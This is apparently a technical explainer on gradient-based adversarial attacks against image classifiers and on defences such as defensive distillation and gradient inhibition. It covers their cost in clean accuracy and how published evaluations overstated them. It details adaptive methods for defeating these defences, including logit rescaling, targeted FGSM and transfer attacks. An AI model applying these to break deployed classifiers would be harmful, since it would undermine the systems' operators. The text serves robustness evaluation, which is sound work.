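# Defences that restrict gradients against adversarial attacks: their cost in clean accuracy and how it is measured

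## How gradient-based attacks work and what a defence reports

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "frog". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. In the most effective attacks, the attacker calculates the gradient, which describes how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker. The attacker then changes all the pixels at once in the directions that increase the error. Many proposed defences therefore shrink, hide, randomise or cap the gradient. Such a defence can also make the classifier worse at labelling ordinary pictures, so a fair evaluation has to weigh that loss against the protection the defence gives.

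### From pixels to a loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a classifier as a chain of layers that ends in one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₘ, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The predicted label is the class with the largest p. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change p, so p depends only on the differences between logits.

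Training also requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class y. If that probability is 0.99, the loss is 0.01; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. These derivatives form the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which the backpropagation routine used in training can compute with little computation.

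### One step: FGSM on three pixels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into an attack with one line of arithmetic, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.

Suppose images have three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and there are two classes, A and B. The logit of B is always 0. The logit of A is

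z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.8

The correct class of the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) is A. Its logit is 0.3, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.574, and the loss is 0.55. The input gradient is (0.574 − 1) times the weights (3, −2, 1), which is (−1.28, 0.85, −0.43). So the loss rises if the first and third pixels get darker and the second gets brighter. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the image to (0.5, 0.6, 0.2). The logit falls to −0.3, the probability of A falls to 0.426, and the predicted class changes to B.

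Changing each pixel by at most 0.1 moved the logit by 0.6, which is 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1). Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the logit moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels while the change to each one stays at ε. On an image of 784 pixels with weights as large as these, an ε of about 0.0004, a tenth of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, would also move the logit by 0.6. Trained networks may have smaller weights, but the same calculation applies.

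FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the limit for a linear two-class model, and an approximation that is often good enough for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it at ε = 0.25 to attack a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s and 7s, and the model's error rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network (a neural network built from piecewise-linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

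### Many steps: PGD

The loss of a deep network curves, so a gradient taken at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)))

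where α is the step size and Π is the projection: if a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, Π puts it back at the edge of the allowed range. Evaluators usually start from a random point inside that range. They may also run the attack several times and keep the worst outcome for each image, as Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts.

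The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD-perturbed images, a method known as adversarial training, and attacked it at a fixed ε. It labelled 56.1% of the test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. That is plausible for networks with usable gradients, like theirs, but it gives little assurance about a network whose designers have altered the gradient.

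### How far the attacker may go

Without a limit, the attacker could replace the frog with a picture of a truck. Papers therefore fix a perturbation limit ε and a norm, which measures the size of the change. The maximum norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. The perturbation in the three-pixel example has a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 0.17.

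A limit of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1, and papers use all three forms. A sensible limit also depends on the images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that people can often still read a handwritten digit under noise of 0.3 per pixel, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most small colour photographs unrecognisable. At 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

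### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, so can compute the input gradient directly. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn.

A black-box attacker may see only the labels that a model returns. The attacker can still train a substitute model and use its gradients, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers started with 100 digit images, asked a model hosted by Amazon to label these and further synthetic images, and trained a substitute on the answers. They then ran FGSM on the substitute and sent the resulting images to Amazon's model. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the attacked images at ε = 0.3.

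An adaptive attack is designed to break a specific defence. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation, because attacks with default settings suit existing defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons. They also hold that a defender must assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have long assumed about ciphers, where only the key is secret.

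### Useless gradients and steadier decisions

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples, although such examples exist nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One such defence replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and has no gradient to follow. Masking can also arise by accident, when training produces gradients that point in unhelpful directions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the defence's design causes the masking.

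Multiplying both logits of the three-pixel classifier by 1,000 masks its gradient without changing the label of any image, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. The logit of A for the example image is now 300, the computer rounds A's probability to exactly 1, and the input gradient becomes exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, so the attack fails. The altered image (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) still gets the label B, as it did before the multiplication, and an adaptive attacker would find it by dividing the logits by 1,000 before running FGSM.

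If the designer instead changes the logit of A to 3x₁ − 1.2, the example image scores 0.6. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower that only to 0.3, so the label stays A whatever method the attacker uses. This classifier really is less sensitive, but it ignores two of its three pixels. If those pixels carry information about the class, it will misclassify some ordinary images that the old one got right.

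Both changes defeat FGSM on this image, so an evaluation that used only FGSM would score them the same. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker or make the classifier's decisions less sensitive to small changes in the input, and there is no reason to expect both to reduce accuracy by the same amount. When a paper reports that attacks now fail and accuracy has barely dropped, readers therefore need to know which of the two the defence achieved.

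### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of small images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in ten classes, 0 to 9. The images are greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, 32 pixels square. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 1,000 test images of each. Undefended networks in this literature typically reach about 99% accuracy on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues report 99.3% and 95%, and Mądry and colleagues report 99.2% and 95.2%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

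Researchers kept using these sets for practical reasons. The images need little preparation, and their small size reduces computation, which matters a lot because PGD requires a new gradient for every step on every image. The accuracy of undefended models is also high and well known, so a loss of a few points is easy to see.

MNIST makes defences look stronger than they are. Its pixels are nearly all either ink or background, so a classifier can tolerate large changes in grey level and still recognise the digit. Athalye and colleagues call MNIST a much easier task than CIFAR-10 and warn that this makes it difficult to compare defences across datasets.

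### Three measures and a conversion

Clean accuracy, A, is the share of unmodified test images that the model labels correctly. The accuracy cost of a defence is the clean accuracy of the undefended reference model minus that of the defended model. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy is 95.2% without the defence and 87.3% with it, a difference of 7.9 percentage points. Robust accuracy, R, is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. The attack success rate, s, is the share of attacked images whose predicted label the attack changes.

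Papers differ on which images they count in that last share. Das (2017), in *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* counts every misclassified image among the 10,000 attacked. Amazon's model had a clean accuracy of 92.17%, so by that method an attack that changed nothing would score 7.8%. Carlini and colleagues note the inconsistency in a footnote and add that some papers count any change of label, even when the original label was wrong.

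With s counted over correctly classified images, the conversion is simple. Out of N test images the model gets A·N right, the attack flips a share s of those, and the rest survive:

R = A(1 − s)

This counts an image that the model got wrong before the attack as wrong afterwards too, which is fair because the attacker could have left it unchanged. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, has A = 87.3% and R = 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Of 10,000 images, 8,730 start out correct and 4,580 stay correct, so the attack flips 4,150 and s = 4,150/8,730 = 47.5%. Counting errors among all the images would give 54.2% for the same experiment.

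The gap between those two figures is (1 − A)(1 − s). It is only 0.3 points for the attack on Amazon's model, because the attack flipped nearly every prediction, and 6.7 points for the adversarially trained network. The choice of denominator therefore matters most when a defence seems to work and has lowered clean accuracy somewhat, which is when a reader wants to compare the gain in robustness with the loss in accuracy.

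Attack success rate can also mislead when reported alone. A classifier that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero, since no perturbation changes the label, yet its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%. When Mądry and colleagues applied adversarial training to very small networks, some of them did end up predicting one fixed class.

The table compares the measures using Durgule's results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset in the same format as MNIST but with images of clothing. The attack is PGD at ε = 0.2. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

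| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success (over correct images) | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.61% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 8.35% | 90.3% | 5.6 points |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 68.24% | 19.2% | 7.2 points |

At ε = 0.1 the middle model has a robust accuracy of 72.98%, so a robustness figure means very little without its perturbation limit. The figure depends as much on the attack used. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. This is one reason many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of the main robustness benchmark.

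## Making the softmax saturate: defensive distillation and gradient inhibition

Multiplying the logits of the three-pixel classifier by 1,000 stopped FGSM without changing any label. Two published defences have much the same effect on real networks. Defensive distillation, from 2015, trains a network so that its logits are far larger than usual. Gradient inhibition, from 2018, enlarges the weights in a network's last layer after training. Large logits saturate the softmax. One class gets a probability so close to 1 that a small change to the image hardly changes it, and the input gradient almost disappears.

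The original papers on both defences report that attack success fell from around 90% to about 5% or less, with almost no loss of accuracy. Later attacks showed that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Nobody seems to have tested gradient inhibition independently, but probably no classifier could achieve its headline MNIST result against a competent attacker.

### Defensive distillation, step by step

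Engineers first used distillation to compress models, by training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the imitation but gave both networks the same architecture, since they wanted resistance to attack and had no need for a smaller model. Their procedure adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

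pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 20. The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
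3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Training on ordinary labels pushes the network to put all its probability on one class, even when the image looks a little like another. Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to reduce this overconfidence and so make the network respond more smoothly to small changes. They showed that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels. Step 4 removes T, but they argued that the lower sensitivity would persist because the weights stay the same, and added that this needed further formal analysis.

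### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with a saliency-map attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, unlike FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly. The attacker picks a wrong class, uses the gradient to rank pixels by how much changing them would push the network towards that class, sets the highest-ranked ones to a fixed high value and repeats. The attack stops after changing 112 input values, which is one pixel in seven on MNIST. The researchers took 100 test images from each dataset and aimed each image at all nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

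| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at T = 1 left the attack working about as well as before, so the protection came from raising the temperature. Clean accuracy hardly changed. At T = 20, it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST (0.46 points) and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 (0.44 points). Across all the temperatures tested, the largest loss was under 1.28 points on MNIST and 1.37 points on CIFAR-10. The paper gives no exact accuracy for T = 100, where attack success was lowest.

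These success rates count pairs of an image and a target class, so they don't fit the conversion R = A(1 − s). An attacker who would accept any wrong label needs only one of the nine targets to work. On CIFAR-10, 5.11% of 900 attempts is 46 successes, which could come from as few as 6 of the 100 images or as many as 46. By the defenders' own figures, up to 46% of the images might therefore have been vulnerable.

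A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) also tested the defence with FGSM on all 10,000 MNIST test images. At ε = 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images without the defence and on less than 1.5% with distillation at temperature T = 100.

### Why the labels stay and the gradient shrinks

During training at temperature T, the softmax receives z/T instead of z. To produce the probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 20, the logits must therefore be 80, 40 and 0, compared with 4, 2 and 0 in an ordinary network. Step 4 removes the division by 20 but leaves the logits unchanged, so the top class's probability is then only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1.

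Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this growth on MNIST. The absolute values of an image's ten logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The original results also show a trace of this growth. Papernot and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 network's confidence over the test set, counting each mistake as zero. At T = 20 this average was 81.06% and accuracy was 81.39%, so the network's confidence averaged about 99.6% on the images it classified correctly. They presented the higher confidence as an advantage.

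As with the three-pixel classifier, scaling alone doesn't change any labels, so accuracy stays the same. Any change in a distilled network's accuracy must therefore come from the retraining.

The gradient behaves quite differently. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, and for the correct class y it is p_y − 1. Since the probabilities add up to one, the input gradient is

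∇ₓL = Σ pⱼ · ∇ₓ(zⱼ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes j

Every term contains the probability of a wrong class. Here the logit margin m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the wrong classes. With two classes, m is the difference between the logits. The total probability of the wrong classes is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ once m is more than a few units. At m = 5 it is 0.0067. In a two-class model, multiplying the logits by ten raises m to 50 and lowers the probability to 2 × 10⁻²². The multiplication also makes the gradients of the logits ten times larger, but this barely offsets the drop in probability of nearly twenty orders of magnitude.

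### When a tiny gradient stops an attack

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a derivative of −10⁻²⁰ moves a pixel by the full ε, just as a derivative of −1 does. With exact arithmetic, scaling the logits of a two-class model would therefore give no protection against FGSM. With more classes, scaling could change the direction of the gradient because it gives the runner-up class nearly all of the remaining probability, but the runner-up is usually a sensible target for the attack.

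However, computers round numbers, and *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows where the rounding sets in for the standard routines, which compute the correct class's probability as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the usual 32-bit format, adding e⁻ᵐ to 1 has no effect once m passes about 16.6, so the probability is computed as exactly 1 and the correct class's part of the gradient, p_y − 1, as exactly 0. The limit is about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16 and 36.7 in 64-bit numbers.

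The three-pixel classifier gives the example image a margin of 0.3. Multiplying its logits by 100 raises the margin to 30. In 32-bit arithmetic the input gradient is then exactly zero, because the logit of B is constant and contributes nothing, so FGSM returns the original image and the attack fails. In 64-bit arithmetic the gradient is about 10⁻¹¹ in size, but all its signs are correct, so FGSM produces the same altured image (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) as before and the label changes to B. The same classifier's apparent robustness therefore depends on the number format the attacker's software uses.

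In networks with more classes, the gradient can also be wrong without being zero. The computer never adds the wrong classes' small probabilities to 1, so they keep their precision until the margin reaches about 88. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct, the derivatives should be about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Barron and colleagues show that standard code returns zero for the first. They study the error because it causes sudden jumps in the loss during training, but an attacker who calls the same routines gets the same wrong derivatives. The attack would then aim only to raise the wrong classes' scores, not to lower the correct class's score.

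For a network distilled at temperature T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues ran their experiments in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so the attacker had almost no usable gradient for most of those images. They interpreted the small gradients as evidence of a smoother model, but the loss of precision is a simpler explanation of why the attack failed.

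Saturation can hide adversarial examples in other defences too. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack had very little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the same attack far more effective.

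*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clean accuracy of 81.30% for that defence, called neural level sets. Under PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, its robust accuracy appears to be 79.12%. When the attacker divides the logits at each step by the gap between the two largest, robust accuracy drops to 40.15%, close to the 39.77% measured with AutoAttack. The attack's success rate on correctly classified images rises from 2.7% to 50.6% with this change.

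The other fourteen CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues attacked under the same 8/255 limit lost only about 0.5 to 3 points from the rescaling. Rounding therefore does little to weaken most gradient attacks on most models. A large drop after rescaling suggests that the model's logits had been protecting it from the attack.

### Attacks fitted to distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the distilled MNIST network at T = 100, the setting that had been hardest to attack. Its clean accuracy was 99.1%, compared with 99.4% for their ordinary network. They then changed the saliency-map attack to divide the logits by T before applying the softmax, which undoes step 4 when computing gradients. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The new attack produced the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time, compared with 0.45% for the original attack, and changed 36 pixels on average.

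Against the ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is somewhat unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. The comparison still provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool, and distillation had lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

In their longer study of the same year, Carlini and Wagner built new attacks for three measures of perturbation size: the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm. Each attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, though the perturbations had to be somewhat larger than on ordinary networks. With a randomly chosen target class, the average maximum-norm change rose from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10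 increase is large in relative terms, so distillation may have made that network's decisions slightly harder to change. But 0.023 is about 6/255, below the 8/255 that evaluations commonly allow.

They also checked whether training at a higher temperature T made networks more robust, so that attacks needed larger perturbations. On MNIST, the correlation between T and the average perturbation size was −0.05, effectively zero. Over the same range of temperatures, the old saliency-map attack failed more often as T rose, as it had in the original tests.

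An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradient. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified by a wide margin. When they made the margin wide enough, nearly all the examples also fooled the distilled network. They needed a wider margin than for transfer between two ordinary networks (40 against 20 on their scale), so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

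However, when they divided the logits by T and ran FGSM, distillation still blocked the attack, and they could not explain why. Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM result therefore remains partly unexplained. The defence still fails, since on average a maximum-norm change of 0.18 was enough to reach a chosen wrong class on the distilled MNIST network, well below the ε = 0.3 at which FGSM had failed.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at T = 50, attacked them with FGSM, and examined the resulting images. On MNIST and notMNIST, a similar dataset of letters, most of the images were identical to the originals because the gradient had rounded to zero. These images failed to fool any network, including the undefended ones. The distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse,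 on FGSM images made using other networks.

They then made a small change to the attack that required no knowledge of distillation. Ordinary FGSM increases the loss for the correct class, while the targeted version decreases the loss for a wrong class t that the attacker chooses. The derivative of that loss with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1. In a saturated network p_t is nearly zero, so the derivative is close to −1 and does not round to zero. As expected, the gradients of their distilled networks no longer vanished, and the networks became as vulnerable as the others.

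Papernot and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. An attacker can do so with little computation by dividing by T, choosing a target class or using another network's gradient.

### Gradient inhibition

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems*, studied networks compressed to fit on small devices. Their compression method randomly sorts connections into groups, and all connections in a group share one stored weight. The compressed networks were a little harder to attack with FGSM than uncompressed ones, and their weights covered a range up to four times as wide. Liu and colleagues reasoned that larger weights give larger logits, which push the softmax outputs towards 0 and 1 and shrink the gradient.

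Gradient inhibition produces the larger weights directly. After training, the defender replaces each weight w in the last fully connected layer with

w′ = w + τ · sign(w)

where τ is a small positive constant. Positive weights move up by τ and negative weights move down by τ. The method needs no retraining, which makes it much cheaper than distillation.

On MNIST, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the attack's average success rate at ε = 0.5 from 87.99% to 4.77% across one uncompressed network and several compressed ones. The uncompressed network had the largest fall, from 95.81% to 1.24%. On CIFAR-10, the average over four networks fell from 86.74% to 4.64%.

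These figures come from one-step FGSM, with a variant for compressed networks that computes the gradient through the shared weights. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network, but the attacker did not compensate for the enlarged weights, so the attack was white-box but not adaptive. They counted an attack as successful whenever the network's prediction differed from its prediction on the clean image, even if the clean prediction was wrong. This choice makes almost no difference on MNIST, where clean accuracy is above 99%, but it matters more on CIFAR-10, where the network misclassifies more of the clean images.

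They report that accuracy stays "at the same level" for τ between 0.1 and 0.5. The evidence is a chart for CIFAR-10 and a remark that MNIST shows a similar trend. This isn't enough to calculate the drop in accuracy to within a percentage point, and the drop can't be assumed to be zero with this defence.

### Why gradient inhibition can change decisions

Unlike multiplication by a constant, the rule enlarges small weights far more than large ones in relative terms. With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.12, six times its old value, while a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.4 and grows by only a third. If hᵢ are the features that enter the last layer, the new logit is

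z′ = Σ wᵢhᵢ + τ · Σ sign(wᵢ)hᵢ

The first sum is the original logit. The second is a cruder sum in which every feature counts equally per unit, regardless of its trained weight.

The two sums can favour different classes. Suppose class A has weights of 0.3, −0.02 and −0.02, the features are 1, 2 and 2, and the logit of class B is fixed at 0. The old logit of A is 0.3 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.22, so the network predicts A. With τ = 0.1 it becomes 0.4 − 0.24 − 0.24 = −0.08, and the network predicts B because the two features that had very small weights after training now outweigh the first.

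In a trained network the two sums probably agree for most images, since a feature that counted in favour of a class still does, which would explain how accuracy could stay nearly level. But the weights change considerably. Those of the uncompressed MNIST network lay within about ±0.1. If that holds for its last layer, τ = 0.5 leaves every non-zero weight there with a size between 0.5 and 0.6, so the layer retains little more than the signs. A network might still classify well with such weights, but a measured accuracy is needed to support the claim.

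The same sum explains how such a small τ can saturate the softmax. The last layer of the MNIST network takes 512 features. If these averaged 0.5 and their weights for some class were all positive, τ = 0.1 would raise that class's logit by 0.1 × 512 × 0.5 = 25.6. In practice the weights have mixed signs, so the change is smaller, but a margin of 16.6 is enough for the rounding to begin. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples with the same arithmetic.

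An attacker with access to the weights could also try to undo the defence. At τ = 0.1, no weight in the last layer lies between −0.1 and 0.1 except exact zeros, so the attacker can easily guess τ from the gap. Subtracting it restores the original network and its gradient. Adversarial examples made on that network would probably fool the defended one too if, as Liu and colleagues report, the two agree on nearly all ordinary images.

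### The grey-image argument

There is reason to doubt the MNIST result even without running that attack. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a limit of ε = 0.5 lets an attacker turn every test image into the same grey square without using a gradient.

All 10,000 images are now the same grey square, so a classifier that gives each image one label must give them all the same label, and it can be right only on the images of that digit. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network did assign digits to blank images, labelling an all-black one "1" and an all-white one "8". The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 images, so no classifier can exceed 11.35% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. If a classifier's clean accuracy is 99.3%, the true attack success rate must be at least 88.6%.

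Liu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.24% on the uncompressed network. Its clean accuracy was 99.29% before the defence, and if that didn't change, their figure implies a robust accuracy of about 98%. The grey square shows that this is at least 86 points too high. Even the average success rate of 87.99% against their undefended networks is no better than an attacker could achieve with plain grey squares.

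*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) uses the same reasoning against a defence made of several classifiers, which kept nearly 40% accuracy at a maximum-norm limit of 0.5. Its designers had cited the falling accuracy curve as proof that they were not masking gradients. The paper replies that the curve should have fallen much further, and that the defence "*must* be breaking the gradient descent process somehow".

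The argument depends on the pixel scale, which Liu and colleagues do not state. It also works for pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, because black and white are again 1 apart. It fails for pixels from −1 to 1, because ε = 0.5 is then only a quarter of the range, too little to turn a black pixel and a white one the same grey. It also fails if they standardised the images, which stretches the MNIST range to more than 3. A scale from 0 to 255 is implausible, because a change of half a grey level would be very unlikely to let a one-step attack fool 95.81% of MNIST images.

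The pixel scale most likely ran from 0 to 1. Papernot and colleagues used that scale for MNIST, and the values of ε that Liu and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, are typical of it. Their introductory example, a photograph of a dog that a network mistakes for a bear, uses ε = 0.005, a little over one grey level on that scale. The low success rate very probably means that FGSM missed existing adversarial examples. If the scale was wider, the result would no longer be impossible, but it would still rest on one single-step attack that was not adapted to the defence.

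### Successors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied the idea within the year in *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*. They removed most of a network's weights, which made it seven times smaller, and then modified the last layer with a rule inspired by gradient inhibition. They claim that the modified network resists FGSM and its iterated form when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system. In the same presentation, they describe Carlini and Wagner's attack as the strongest iterative attack in the literature, but they make no claim about it in their conclusion.

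Two of the original designers, Liu and Wen (2023), published a larger version in *Model Compression Hardens Deep Neural Networks*. It combines a compressed classifier with several forms of gradient inhibition, which suppress and randomise the gradient without retraining. The compressed classifier is meant to improve the decision boundary itself, so the design no longer relies only on making the gradient useless. Liu and Wen report that it greatly lowers attack success in white-box and black-box tests, including strong adaptive white-box attacks.

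That claim is much stronger than the one from 2018 and answers the most obvious objection to the earlier work. However, nobody appears to have published an independent test of either version. Distillation also looked strong while only its designers were testing it, and outsiders then broke it with minor changes to an existing attack. A convincing test of the later version would have to deal with the random part of the gradient as well as the large logits, so dividing the logits by a constant might not be enough.

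## Blocking or randomising gradients at inference

Enlarging the logits does not change the classifier's labels. Other defences change what the network computes each time it classifies an image, by rounding the pixels, making random choices inside the network or first repairing the image in a long loop. These steps make the attacker's gradient unreliable, but they also change how the network processes every ordinary image. They can therefore lower clean accuracy, and may still give no protection.

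The main evidence comes from Athalye and colleagues, who in 2018 attacked nine defences from papers newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part.

### Rounding the image

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. The network therefore cannot distinguish between the roughly 26 of an ordinary image's 256 brightness levels that share each code. The encoding's designers wanted to break networks' nearly linear behaviour, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding also has a derivative of zero between thresholds and no derivative at them, so backpropagation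 through it returns no useful gradient.

The staircase does much less to stop the perturbation itself. At ε = 0.031, an attacker can push any pixel within 0.031 of a threshold across it. If pixel values are spread evenly over ten levels, about 56% of pixels are that close.

Bit-depth reduction also rounds each pixel. Five bits leave 32 brightness levels, so faint shading disappears.

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine check. It then rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The standard steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which human eyes notice least, so fine texture and sharp edges lose the most detail. A network trained on uncompressed photographs may depend on that detail.

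JPEG has a quality setting that scales all the step sizes, so it is a convenient example of a defence with adjustable strength. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), several of whom also designed gradient inhibition, plotted accuracy and attack success against this setting. They trained MobileNet, a small network, on quality-100 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and tested it on ordinary and FGSM images at qualities of 100, 90, 75 and 50. Clean accuracy and attack success both fell with stronger compression. At quality 50, the attack still succeeded 62% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 8 points lower than at quality 100.

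That is a poor trade-off, probably because the measured FGSM perturbation was spread almost evenly over the 64 patterns, whereas JPEG rounds mainly the fine ones. Much of the perturbation therefore survives compression strong enough to remove real detail. Plain FGSM also does not account for the compression, so an attacker who did could expect to succeed more often.

### A smooth stand-in for the blocked step

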